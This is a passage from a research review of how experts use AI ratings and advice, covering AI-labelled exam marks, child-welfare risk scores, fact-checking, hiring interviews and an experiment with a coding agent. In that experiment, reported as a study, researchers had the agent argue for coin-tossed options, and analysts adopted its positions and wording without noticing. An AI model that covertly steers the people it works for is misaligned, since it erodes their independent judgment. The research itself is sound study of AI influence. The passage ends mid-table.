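When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the average distance by 22% compared with the human label, after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subject and county. Without these adjustments, the difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. By either estimate, the pupil lost only a fraction of a mark because of the label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

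There is fairly good evidence that the label matters for harsh marks, but weaker evidence that it matters more for harsh marks than for lenient ones, because the interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect of 0.30. Goulas and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the two when they analysed all the teachers together. But if we treat the two estimates in the table as independent, they differ by 0.41, with an interval from about −0.15 to +0.96.

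The experiment also did not find that a low rating from an AI moves experts more than a high one. Teachers who saw the AI label ended further from the fair mark when the suggestion was too lenient (1.81) than when it was too harsh (1.58). Some may have been reluctant to give a pupil 2 out of 10. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so it is impossible to say how far the suggested 5 moved anyone's mark.

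The teachers could see all the evidence and work out the right mark from the list of correct and incorrect answers, so a rational expert would have ignored the suggested mark in every version. The result therefore differs from the asymmetry in Bayes' rule, where missed evidence weakens high ratings and invented evidence weakens low ones. Teachers showed automation bias when they left a wrong AI mark in place, but they also failed to fully correct a colleague's marks.

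To find out why teachers changed harsh marks less when the marks were labelled as an AI's, Goulas and colleagues asked them to rate the grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect each of these opinions accounts for. Perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the opinions overlap. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and so left strict marks from an AI in place.

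This explanation has problems. Goulas and colleagues say the AI label went with higher perceived ability when the mark was harsh. That is hard to reconcile with their report, elsewhere in the paper, that teachers rated the human grader as more able whether or not the mark was harsh, with a smaller gap when it was. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so those who had accepted the suggested mark may have rated the grader more highly to justify doing so. Goulas and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. "Ability" here also meant the grader's general competence, so it is unclear whether teachers were thinking about how thoroughly it had read the exercise.

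The pattern was more consistent for lenient marks. Teachers rated the AI lower than the human on all five qualities, and the lower ratings were associated with fuller correction.

The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who described themselves as good with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers and those less confident with technology. Some intervals for these groups overlap, so the differences between them are tentative. Still, the results don't support the idea that people comfortable with technology are better at catching its mistakes.

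The teachers were not enthusiastic about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their belief that AI could grade fairly averaged 0.03, and their willingness to let it do so averaged −1.03. The label still affected their marks, which is another sign that general attitudes to AI are poor predictors of how much people rely on it.

### Analysts who worked alongside an agent

The officers and teachers received a finished number, but an agent can also influence an expert while the work is still under way. The Insider reported that Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment on this on 27 October 2026. Fifty analysts experienced in causal inference (working out causes and effects from data) used an agent called Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme, and had to recommend whether the cooperative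 should expand it.

On the way, each analyst made four choices about method:

- how to measure productivity, for example as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost;
- which comparison to use;
- whether to estimate the effect for all the cooperative's farms or only for those in the programme;
- how to weight the data.

Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. According to Mediafax, the agent had to argue for its assigned option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

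The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share for each choice, from 92% for the measure of productivity to 81% for which farms to include. If the analysts followed the agent equally often whichever option it favored, they chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favored it and 14% when the agent favored the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

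Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% is a rough estimate of how often analysts would have changed their minds anyway, so most of the switching when the agent disagreed was due to the agent.

This is strong evidence that the agent influenced the analysts, but not that they judged badly. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a convincing and sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence, and an analyst with no strong preference lost little by accepting a defensible suggestion. However, a coin toss had chosen the agent's side, so its support for an option was no evidence that the option was better. Its arguments may have been good, but the analysts heard a determined case for only one of the two options.

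Many of the analysts didn't notice, or didn't mention, how much they had taken from the agent. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% used at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% said where the arguments came from. While 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as those who thought it had taken the lead. The researchers warn in UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* that even experts may struggle to notice their own reliance on AI.

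The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the other side. This 18-point difference is uncertain because there were only 50 analysts. If they were split evenly between the two sides, the 95% interval would run from about −9 to +45 points. TecnoAndroid reports a test on a broader measure of the recommendation, which also counted an option to extend the trial. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no effect, was 0.037 without adjustments and 0.069 in the main analysis. Both p-values are for an effect in the expected direction only. Testing for an effect in either direction would roughly double them, so neither would be below the usual threshold of 0.05.

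According to the researchers, there was less room for persuasion by this stage because the analysts had calculated results and a target to compare them with, a 3–4% increase in productivity. But the results depended on the four earlier choices, so the agent could still have affected the recommendation by influencing the calculation. An expert who checks only whether the final number meets the target would miss this influence.

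The experiment covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, which may be smaller in ordinary use. The agent may also have improved the work. Analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and 3 of the 50 made serious errors of method. Another 11 analysts, who had chosen to work without AI, took 90 minutes, and 6 of them made serious errors. But this group was less experienced on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent caused the difference.

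The study concerned an agent's arguments about method. The case was fictional, so the agent did not have to find evidence in the outside world, and the researchers didn't vary what analysts believed about its information gathering. The study is still relevant to experts who compare their conclusions. Several teams using the same model could agree because their agents shared a preference, and treating that agreement as independent confirmation would be correlation neglect.

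### Possible reasons for the difference

The experiments differed in many ways at once, so any explanation of why the analysts moved so much and the admissions officers so little is an interpretation. The low admission rate can't explain the difference, which remains when the effects are measured in odds. In the admissions study, the higher score multiplied the odds of admission by about 1.1, with an upper bound of about 1.3. Changing which side the agent took multiplied the odds that analysts would choose an option by about 38 for the choices of method and about 2 for the final recommendation.

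This may be partly because officers saw only a score, while analysts heard an argument. A score of 8 gives an officer no reasons to weigh against an essay or a teacher's letter. The analysts were given reasons, and evidently found them useful enough to repeat. An argument also gives an expert more to check, so a poor one might have moved the analysts less than a bare number would have.

The officers also considered the score alongside the rest of the file and the university's priorities, and the university had presented the score as a rough guide to where they should look. The analysts, by contrast, worked on a joint task in which the agent was the main source of suggestions. Their results partly support this explanation, since the agent had much less influence on their final recommendation, where they had estimates and a target to guide them. But the two kinds of decision differed in other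 ways, and the estimate of the agent's influence on the recommendation is imprecise.

Who did the groundwork may matter most. Admissions officers could read an application and form an opinion independently of the score, whereas the analysts were still forming their opinions as they worked with the agent. Analysts who had already stated a view ended up on the agent's side about 77% of the time, the average of 60% when it disagreed with them and 94% when it agreed. The overall figure was 86%, so analysts without a stated view must have followed the agent more than 86% of the time. TecnoAndroid describes a similar pattern in five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Far fewer admitted to not knowing when they saw an AI's suggestion, which was deliberately wrong.

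An expert with little evidence of her own should give an agent more weight, so some of this difference is rational. But experts who have their own evidence can still be swayed. The Greek teachers had a complete list of correct and incorrect answers, yet their final marks were still, on average, well over a point away from the fair mark.

The stakes also differed. The officers were making real decisions in an institution that expected them to use their discretion, while the teachers and analysts worked on invented cases. But the judges in Virginia were also making real decisions, and the scores did affect their sentences, so high stakes alone don't stop a rating from influencing experts.

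If the groundwork explanation is right, measuring how far an expert moves after seeing a rating can understate an agent's influence. The investment analyst who gave the hospital-software company a 7 might hardly react to a bare 3 from the fund's agent. But if the agent had chosen the competitors she compared the company with and built her revenue forecast, it could have influenced the 7 before she wrote it down, and her weight on advice would not reflect that influence.

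## Do experts discount a rating when they doubt the information behind it?

Experts follow a rating less often when it rests on bad information, at least if they can see better information themselves. It is much harder to show that doubt is the reason. In the clearest real-world case, child welfare workers in Pennsylvania overrode wrong risk scores more often than right ones, apparently without noticing that anything was wrong with the scores. Researchers who ask people about an AI have mostly asked how good it is overall, and seldom whether it found the right evidence.

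### A fault in the data behind a risk score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk score for calls to its child welfare hotline. The workers who take these calls decide whether the county should investigate a family. Scores run from 1 to 20, and a higher score means higher risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how the workers responded when some of the scores were wrong.

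The score comes from a statistical model that uses county records of a family's earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health services. For each child, the model predicts whether the authorities will place the child outside the home and whether someone will call the hotline about the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. When a child's placement score was 18 or above, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, but a worker could decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

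The tool queries databases for information about each family, although it doesn't plan its own searches as an agent does. Some queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool missed information in the records, and a family with several earlier referrals could be scored as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers had seen with recalculated ones. Most were right or nearly right, but some were far off. A few inputs also differed simply because the county may learn more about the adults in a case as it develops.

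Workers saw the score without a list of the inputs behind it. But they had the information from the call and could look up the family in the county's data system, which still held the correct records.

The workers did use the score. Among cases that the recalculated scores put in the mandatory group, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. The overall share investigated stayed at about 45%, so the tool changed which families they investigated rather than how many.

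Hotline workers also followed wrong scores less often. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited these families, they accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers were right to consider more than the score, although the social workers' decisions were also human judgments and may have drawn on the same records.

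Workers corrected much less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale. Perhaps a worker reading a file is more likely to notice an alarming record that the score doesn't reflect than to notice that nothing in the file justifies a high score.

The workers could have done all this without doubting the tool. For example, two families might both have a displayed score of 12. The score is right for one family but should be 18 for the other, because the queries missed three earlier referrals. A worker who reads both files will find those referrals and be more likely to investigate that family, even if she trusts both scores equally and gives them the same weight. She is responding to what she found in the files, but in the data she will seem to have distrusted the incorrect score.

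One result does suggest that workers gave some scores less weight than others. Among all cases that should have been mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or low, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. If they had given every score the same weight, they should have investigated less often when the score was that low. They may have disregarded the score when the file was alarming enough.

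But this result is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71%. If the displayed score made no difference in these cases, introducing scores shouldn't have led workers to investigate more of them. Introducing the tool may have prompted workers to read the records more closely, or the cases with badly wrong scores may have been unusual in other ways.

De-Arteaga and colleagues add that a worker might accept the score as an estimate of long-term risk and still decline to investigate because of a recent investigation, a staff shortage or what the caller said.

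They think access to the original records helped the workers, as did experience of making these decisions before the score existed. They are unsure whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, gives some reason for concern. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without the tool. The newer workers may have been checking less, but deferring may also have been sensible because they had less skill of their own to rely on.

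Showing workers the tool's inputs might not have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might have spotted the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. An agent's report usually comes with a summary of its evidence, so it carries the same risk.

### What workers think the score gets wrong

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues) and *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) examine how workers used algorithmic tools of this kind. In its summary of Cheng and colleagues' research, the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who looked through the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the family's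 present situation.

This worker doubts how the tool uses its evidence. If the prison record was in the county's data, the tool already had it, and the worker objected to counting it. The worker could be wrong, since a model trained on past cases may give weight to an old conviction because such convictions helped predict what happened to children. But those outcomes depended partly on how the authorities treated the families. GroupLens credits the workers with reducing the racial disparities in the tool's scores, whether or not they meant to.

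In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, an unusually direct source. The caseworkers took extremely high and low scores into account and disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, one explanation they gave was that the algorithm put too much emphasis on historical data.

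Experts can ignore a middling score without distrusting it. Such a score may be almost as common among children at risk as among safe children. If so, by Bayes' rule, it should barely change an expert's estimate of a child's risk.

The complaint about historical data is more relevant because it concerns whether the information behind the score is current. But Eiermann and colleagues describe it as a way of rationalising disagreement. A caseworker who already disagreed with the score for another reason would still have had to explain the difference, and could raise this objection to any tool built on past records. To find out whether the doubt came first, researchers would have to ask caseworkers what they thought of the tool's data before they saw its score.

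### Beliefs about how good the source is

Another approach is to give everyone the same advice and see whether people who think more highly of its source use it more. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) did this with online participants in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* The tasks were to place paintings in an art period, recognise American cities from photographs, detect sarcasm in forum posts and guess from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw advice and then answered again.

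The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random changes. Half the participants thought it came from an AI and half thought it came from a person, and the researchers told everyone that the source was 80% accurate. In three of the tasks, participants changed their answers more often when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. For paintings, they did so 52% of the time with the AI label and 46% with the human label. For sarcasm, they changed their answers less often with the AI label (34%) than with the human label (40%).

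This pattern matched participants' average expectation that an AI would outperform the average person at every task except detecting sarcasm. Across the four tasks, someone whose belief in the source was one standard deviation stronger had about 28% higher odds of changing an answer. But among those who changed an answer, belief in the source had no detectable effect on how much they changed it. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to use it, and that belief in the source affects only the first decision.

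If experts work this way, their average weight on advice doesn't show how they treat individual ratings. An investment analyst with an average weight of 0.25 might give her agent's ratings a weight of 0.5 in half her cases and ignore them in the rest. If she came to doubt the agent, she would ignore more of its ratings but give the same weight as before to those she used. This would be a crude way to discount, since most doubts justify giving a rating less weight rather than ignoring it.

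The evidence that belief plays a role isn't very solid, though. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting task with the same advice but told some participants it was 65% accurate and others 95%. The estimated effect of belief on whether people changed their answers was about zero in the 65% group, positive in the original 80% group and negative in the 95% group.

The evidence that beliefs about an adviser affect the use of its advice is weaker still for experts. Thirty-seven dermatologists decided from a single photograph whether they would biopsy a skin lesion. Their advice came from a real image model that was right 83% of the time, and it was again labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. They changed their answers about 30% of the time with either label, and their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74%. Their belief about whether an AI or a person was better at the task had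 no statistically significant effect on whether they used the advice or how much. The estimate for whether they used it pointed in the opposite direction from the lay result. With so few dermatologists, a real effect in either direction remains possible.

Dermatologists with more years of practice were less likely to change their answers. They may have had good reason to rely on their own judgment, or they may have been overconfident. Doubts about how the model gathered evidence probably don't explain this, because the dermatologist and the model were judging the same photograph.

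Recruiters seem to have responded more clearly to an AI's quality. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters an algorithm's recommendations. Harvard's D3 institute reports that recruiters with a lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. The task had something close to a right answer. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills, according to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

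*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) cites Dell'Acqua's finding that more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%, and that overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a good AI gives people less reason to make an effort. So an expert who doubts an AI may give its rating less weight and also look harder herself. Looking harder makes her own opinion better, which justifies giving the rating even less weight.

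This effect may not be large in every setting. In their own fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was uncertain. But seeing the AI's assessments made people's own judgments only slightly less accurate, mainly on statements the AI rated as probably false. Neither experiment varied what people believed about how the AI gathered its information.

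### Adjusting from one case to the next

An expert should rely less on an agent when she has important information that it lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people are bad at this. They tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights every time. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naïve advice weighting.

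For example, suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas next week, while the manager expects 140. If her forecast is higher because she knows about an outdoor festival that the algorithm has no data on, 140 may well be right. If it is only a hunch based on the same sales records the algorithm used, she should probably accept 100. A manager who always averages the two forecasts will say 120 in both cases, which gives the algorithm too much weight when she knows about the festival and too little when she has only a hunch.

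In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, and this bias increased their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In such an experiment, an average weight on advice of 0.5 might look reasonable even if it was wrong for nearly every product.

Balakrishnan and colleagues then told participants which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them. This reduced prediction error by 25%. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that people use a prediction differently, and better, when they know what information it uses, probably because they can tell which of their own facts the algorithm lacks. In another experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's prediction only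 because of private information, rather than average it with their own, and error fell by 34%.

These participants weren't experts, however, and the algorithm had a fixed set of inputs. The participants learned what kinds of information it had, but not whether it had collected that information fully and accurately. A list of inputs wouldn't have revealed Allegheny's false zeros, because the tool had a field for earlier referrals but the number in it was wrong.

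Professionals may make better use of what they know. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied an advising programme at Georgia State University in which an algorithm alerted advisors to students at academic risk. In a randomised trial, 520 students received the programme's more intensive advising and 517 received standard advising. Five advisors held 5,269 meetings with the first group and recorded after each one which of 20 interventions they had made, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling.

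To test whether advisors were using information that an algorithm lacked, the researchers compared students with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, who would look alike to an algorithm. If advisors relied only on those data, their choice of which of these students to help should be unrelated to how the students later did, unless the help itself made a difference. For five kinds of intervention, which made up about two-thirds of everything the advisors did, the choice was related to students' later grades or to whether they stayed enrolled. The advisors' notes also suggest that they used other information, since they mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

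Passing this test doesn't prove expertise, and Schechtman and colleagues show that no data of this kind can. An intervention that helped everyone equally could pass even if the people running it had no skill in choosing whom to help. If the researchers tested all 20 interventions, about one would have passed by chance. The programme did work. Its students had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years, and more of them graduated within six. But it had significant benefits only at Georgia State, one of eleven institutions in the wider trial, so the way staff there ran it may have mattered.

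The Georgia State study suggests that experts use private information in their decisions, but it doesn't show that they discount ratings well. Advisors could use what a student told them without deciding how much to trust the algorithm, whereas the manager in the umbrella problem has two conflicting numbers and must settle on one. The algorithm's past risk scores for these students were also unavailable, so the researchers couldn't check whether advisors gave an alert less weight when they knew something it didn't reflect.

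### Overconfidence as a rival explanation

An expert who doesn't doubt a rating can still give it too little weight if she overrates her own analysis. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried to separate this overconfidence from undue doubt about the rating. In 2024 they asked members of the American public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and many also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. GPT-4o was then a leading model. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance of being true were true.

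In the first stage, 1,501 participants were right 73.5% of the time with the AI's help, nearly the same as the AI's own 73.3%, but the participants and the AI were right in different cases. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants got 62% of statements right. They would have done better to copy the AI when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

To find out why they hadn't, the researchers used a second experiment in which participants saw the AI's probability for only some statements. The researchers used the answers given without it to measure how strong participants' own evidence was, then compared the weight participants gave each source with the weight it deserved. On a logarithmic scale where 1 is the correct weight, participants gave their own evidence about 1.6 and the AI's about 0.8.

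A participant might start with no opinion, find evidence that favours "true" by 2 to 1, and then see that the AI favours "false" by 4 to 1. If the two sources are independent, she should conclude that "false" is twice as likely as "true". With a weight of 1.6 on her own evidence and 0.8 on the AI's rating, she treats each as about 3 to 1, so they cancel out and she remains undecided.

Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the participants' neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combined evidence in the same way, but the difference is large.

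The result may not apply to experts. The radiologists in Agarwal's earlier study made the opposite mistake, giving their own evidence a weight of just under 0.9 and the AI's a weight of 0.26. In the same example, a radiologist would treat her own evidence as 1.8 to 1 and the AI's as 1.4 to 1, so she would follow her own assessment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This would fit the idea that experts discount AI because they doubt it. But two studies with different tasks and methods can't establish that, and neither examined what people doubted about the AI.

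The same experiment tested whether it would be better to avoid the problem by letting the AI decide the cases it was sure about:

| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

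The best arrangement gave people only the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's probability as well added just 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People helped because they could judge some statements that the AI couldn't, and they gained little from combining their opinion with the AI's.

This arrangement depends on the AI being uncertain when it should be. An agent might be confident that a company could pay its debts without ever having opened the company's loan agreement. If a fund automated confident ratings, no analyst would review that case, even though it needed one.

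Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. It was right 86.4% of the time with web access and about 80% without it. With web access, the best arrangement would send people only 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and their help would add 0.4 points instead of 2.3. But no participant saw the new model's assessments. The estimate assumes that people respond to a stated probability in the same way however the AI arrived at it, which would be wrong if experts trust an AI more when they know it has searched for evidence.

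### Reputation as a rival explanation

An expert might also override a rating she believes is right. In the mathematical model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), workers do this because following an algorithm can make them look dispensable. The paper has no data of its own.

A worker in the model predicts which of two outcomes will occur. Skilled workers are more accurate than the firm's algorithm, and unskilled workers are less accurate. Each worker knows which kind they are, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's prediction and eventually the outcome. The worker wants the manager to think they are skilled.

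The firm would do best if unskilled workers always followed the algorithm and skilled workers always followed their own judgment. But if only skilled workers disagreed with the algorithm, any disagreement would prove that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start to disagree too. In the stable outcome, unskilled workers override the algorithm some of the time, even though they know it is probably right.

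Weitzner gives an example with equal numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, in which unskilled workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and skilled workers 62%. If everyone behaved as the firm would like, predictions would be right 61% of the time. Instead, unskilled workers who disagree with the algorithm defer to it only about 1.5% of the time, and overall accuracy falls to 58.5%, below the 60% the firm would get by using the algorithm alone.

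The model also predicts that workers will override a less accurate algorithm more often, partly because an override is less likely to be a mistake. Another reason is that skilled workers disagree with a poor algorithm more often, so disagreement becomes a more convincing sign of skill. Experts in a workplace who discount a worse AI more heavily may therefore be responding to doubts about its reliability, but they may also be trying to look skilled.

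Concern for reputation can't fully explain why people discount advice. The fact-checkers and the people who dated paintings were anonymous and had no manager to impress, yet they often gave advice too little weight or ignored it. Reputation could still add to discounting in the workplace. Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, which suggests that professionals have some reason to worry about how using them looks.

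An employer could test the explanation by hiding the agent's rating from managers. In Weitzner's model, this removes the incentive to override, because nobody can tell who disagreed with the algorithm. An analyst who overrides the agent because she doubts its evidence would have no reason to stop. The test would work less well at an investment fund than the model implies, because a fund may never learn how a company it rejected would have done.

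### Which studies isolate information gathering

None of these studies held the rating constant and varied only what experts believed about how the AI had gathered its evidence. The closest studies are De-Arteaga and colleagues' on the quality of the evidence gathering and Balakrishnan and colleagues' on what people knew about an algorithm's information.

| Study | Participants | What differed between cases or groups | Relation to information gathering |
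|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline workers | Whether the tool had calculated the score from correct data | The gathering failed in some cases, but workers apparently didn't know |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Caseworkers | Nothing; the researchers read transcripts | Workers criticised the data, perhaps only after disagreeing with the score |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Lay people and dermatologists | AI or human label; for some lay people, the stated accuracy | Beliefs concerned overall ability |
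| Dell'Acqua | Recruiters | Quality of the AI | Concerned overall quality |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Online participants | Whether they knew the algorithm's inputs | Concerned what the algorithm had, not how well it was collected |
| Schechtman and colleagues | College advisors | Which students they chose to help | Concerned the advisors' own information |
| Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky | Lay fact-checkers | Whether they saw the AI's probability | Concerned the weight on a stated probability |
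| Weitzner | None | Accuracy of a hypothetical algorithm | Concerned overall accuracy |

Findings about overall accuracy can't fill this gap, because they don't distinguish missed evidence, which mainly weakens favourable ratings, from invented evidence, which mainly weakens unfavourable ones. In Allegheny, workers corrected scores that made a family look too safe far more than scores that made it look too dangerous. Knowing that the tool was missing records would have justified this, but they seem to have relied on reading the files instead.

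## What do experts do when the agent has gathered the evidence itself?

Experts seem to accept the evidence an agent has gathered more readily than its verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) found that security analysts at a university kept at least part of an agent's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Two studies of hiring found that recruiters did well with evidence from an AI interviewer, but that doesn't show they trusted it, and one of the studies suggests that many didn't.

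### What a record leaves out

In Allegheny County, hotline workers could compare a risk score with the county's original records. When an agent conducts the interview or search, the expert often has no other record to compare with the agent's. She can read every answer in a transcript, but the transcript doesn't show her which questions the agent left out.

Suppose a fifth of applicants for a call-centre job would leave within a month because they can't work nights. These applicants admit it 80% of the time when asked, and never mention it otherwise. If the transcript shows that the agent asked and the applicant had no objection, the chance that the applicant can't work nights falls from 20% to about 5%. If the agent didn't ask, it stays at 20%. If the recruiter sees only a summary that lists no concerns, and the agent asks about nights half the time, the recruiter should put the chance at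 about 13%.

The transcript is more useful than the summary, but only to a recruiter who thinks to look for the question about nights. She is more likely to look if she has a checklist or has conducted many such interviews.

The agent's rating can also add less once the recruiter has read the transcript, because she then has all of the agent's evidence and risks counting it twice. If she reads only the rating, she avoids counting it twice, but she has to rely on the agent both to gather the evidence and to interpret it.

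### Recruiters and a voice agent

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) treat AI agents as a technology for collecting information. In their experiment, a voice agent or a human recruiter interviewed each applicant. Human recruiters scored the interviews and made every hiring decision, so the agent supplied evidence but no rating.

The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, which hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to the agent and 13,557 to a human interviewer. The rest could choose between the two, and 78% of those who made a choice picked the agent. PSG had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study.

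The agent and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, with up to 14 topics, and could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language test and an analytical test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results before deciding whether to make an offer.

The recruiters were pessimistic about the agent. In the August 2025 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report that 61% expected its interviews to be lower in quality than human ones. They also report that 36% expected the agent's applicants to receive fewer job offers, while 15% expected more, and that 48% expected worse retention, while 13% expected better. The question about interview quality comes closer than most to measuring a belief about information gathering.

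The firm ran the survey after the experiment, and 133 of the 173 recruiters who completed it had already evaluated interviews by the agent. If all 173 answered the question about quality, about half or more of those 133 must have expected worse interviews from the agent even after reviewing some of its interviews.

The outcomes were better than they predicted:

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | Voice agent | Relative increase |
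|---|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The 2026 version also reports that job offers rose by 12%, job starts and retention increased, and the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

Recruiters don't seem to have achieved this by lowering their standards. About 56% of offers after an agent's interview led to at least a month's employment, compared with 53% after a human's. Among recruits who started work, about 82% in both groups were still employed after a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% improvement in retention among people who accepted an offer and started the job, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

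#### What the agent asked

Jabarian and Henkel used a language model to count the topics in the interview transcripts and found that the agent covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers. Half of the agent's interviews covered ten or more, compared with a quarter of the human ones.

The human interviewers may have covered fewer topics without missing anything that mattered. They ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough, compared with about 7% for the agent. A recruiter who stops at that point may already know enough to decide. The share of interviews that the researchers classed as comprehensive differed much less, at 42% for the agent and 39% for humans.

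About 5% of the agent's interviews ended early because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% because the system broke down. These gaps are at least easy to see, since the transcript stops partway through.

It is harder to show that the agent collected more relevant information. Part of the evidence is that its interviews had more of the features that predicted an offer in human-led interviews, such as more exchanges. But these features show what recruiters reward, which may not be what makes someone good at the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent interview can still reward a way of speaking unrelated to job performance. This is less of a concern here, because customer service staff talk to people for a living and the extra recruits mostly stayed. Chicago Booth quotes Jabarian as saying the pattern fits "improved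 signal extraction", meaning that the agent drew out information that predicts a good match.

The 2026 version emphasises consistency. Each recruiter interviews a little differently, which makes applicants harder to compare. Jabarian and Henkel found that the agent conducted more structured and consistent interviews but still responded to individual applicants.

#### How much weight recruiters gave the interviews

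Recruiters gave the agent's interviews slightly higher scores than their own, 2.01 against 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 3, but those scores influenced their decisions less. The table shows how much the chance of an offer rose when an applicant scored one standard deviation higher on each measure. It covers people who applied in person, because recruiters didn't have to record interview scores for the others.

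| Measure | After a human interview | After an agent's interview |
|---|---|---|
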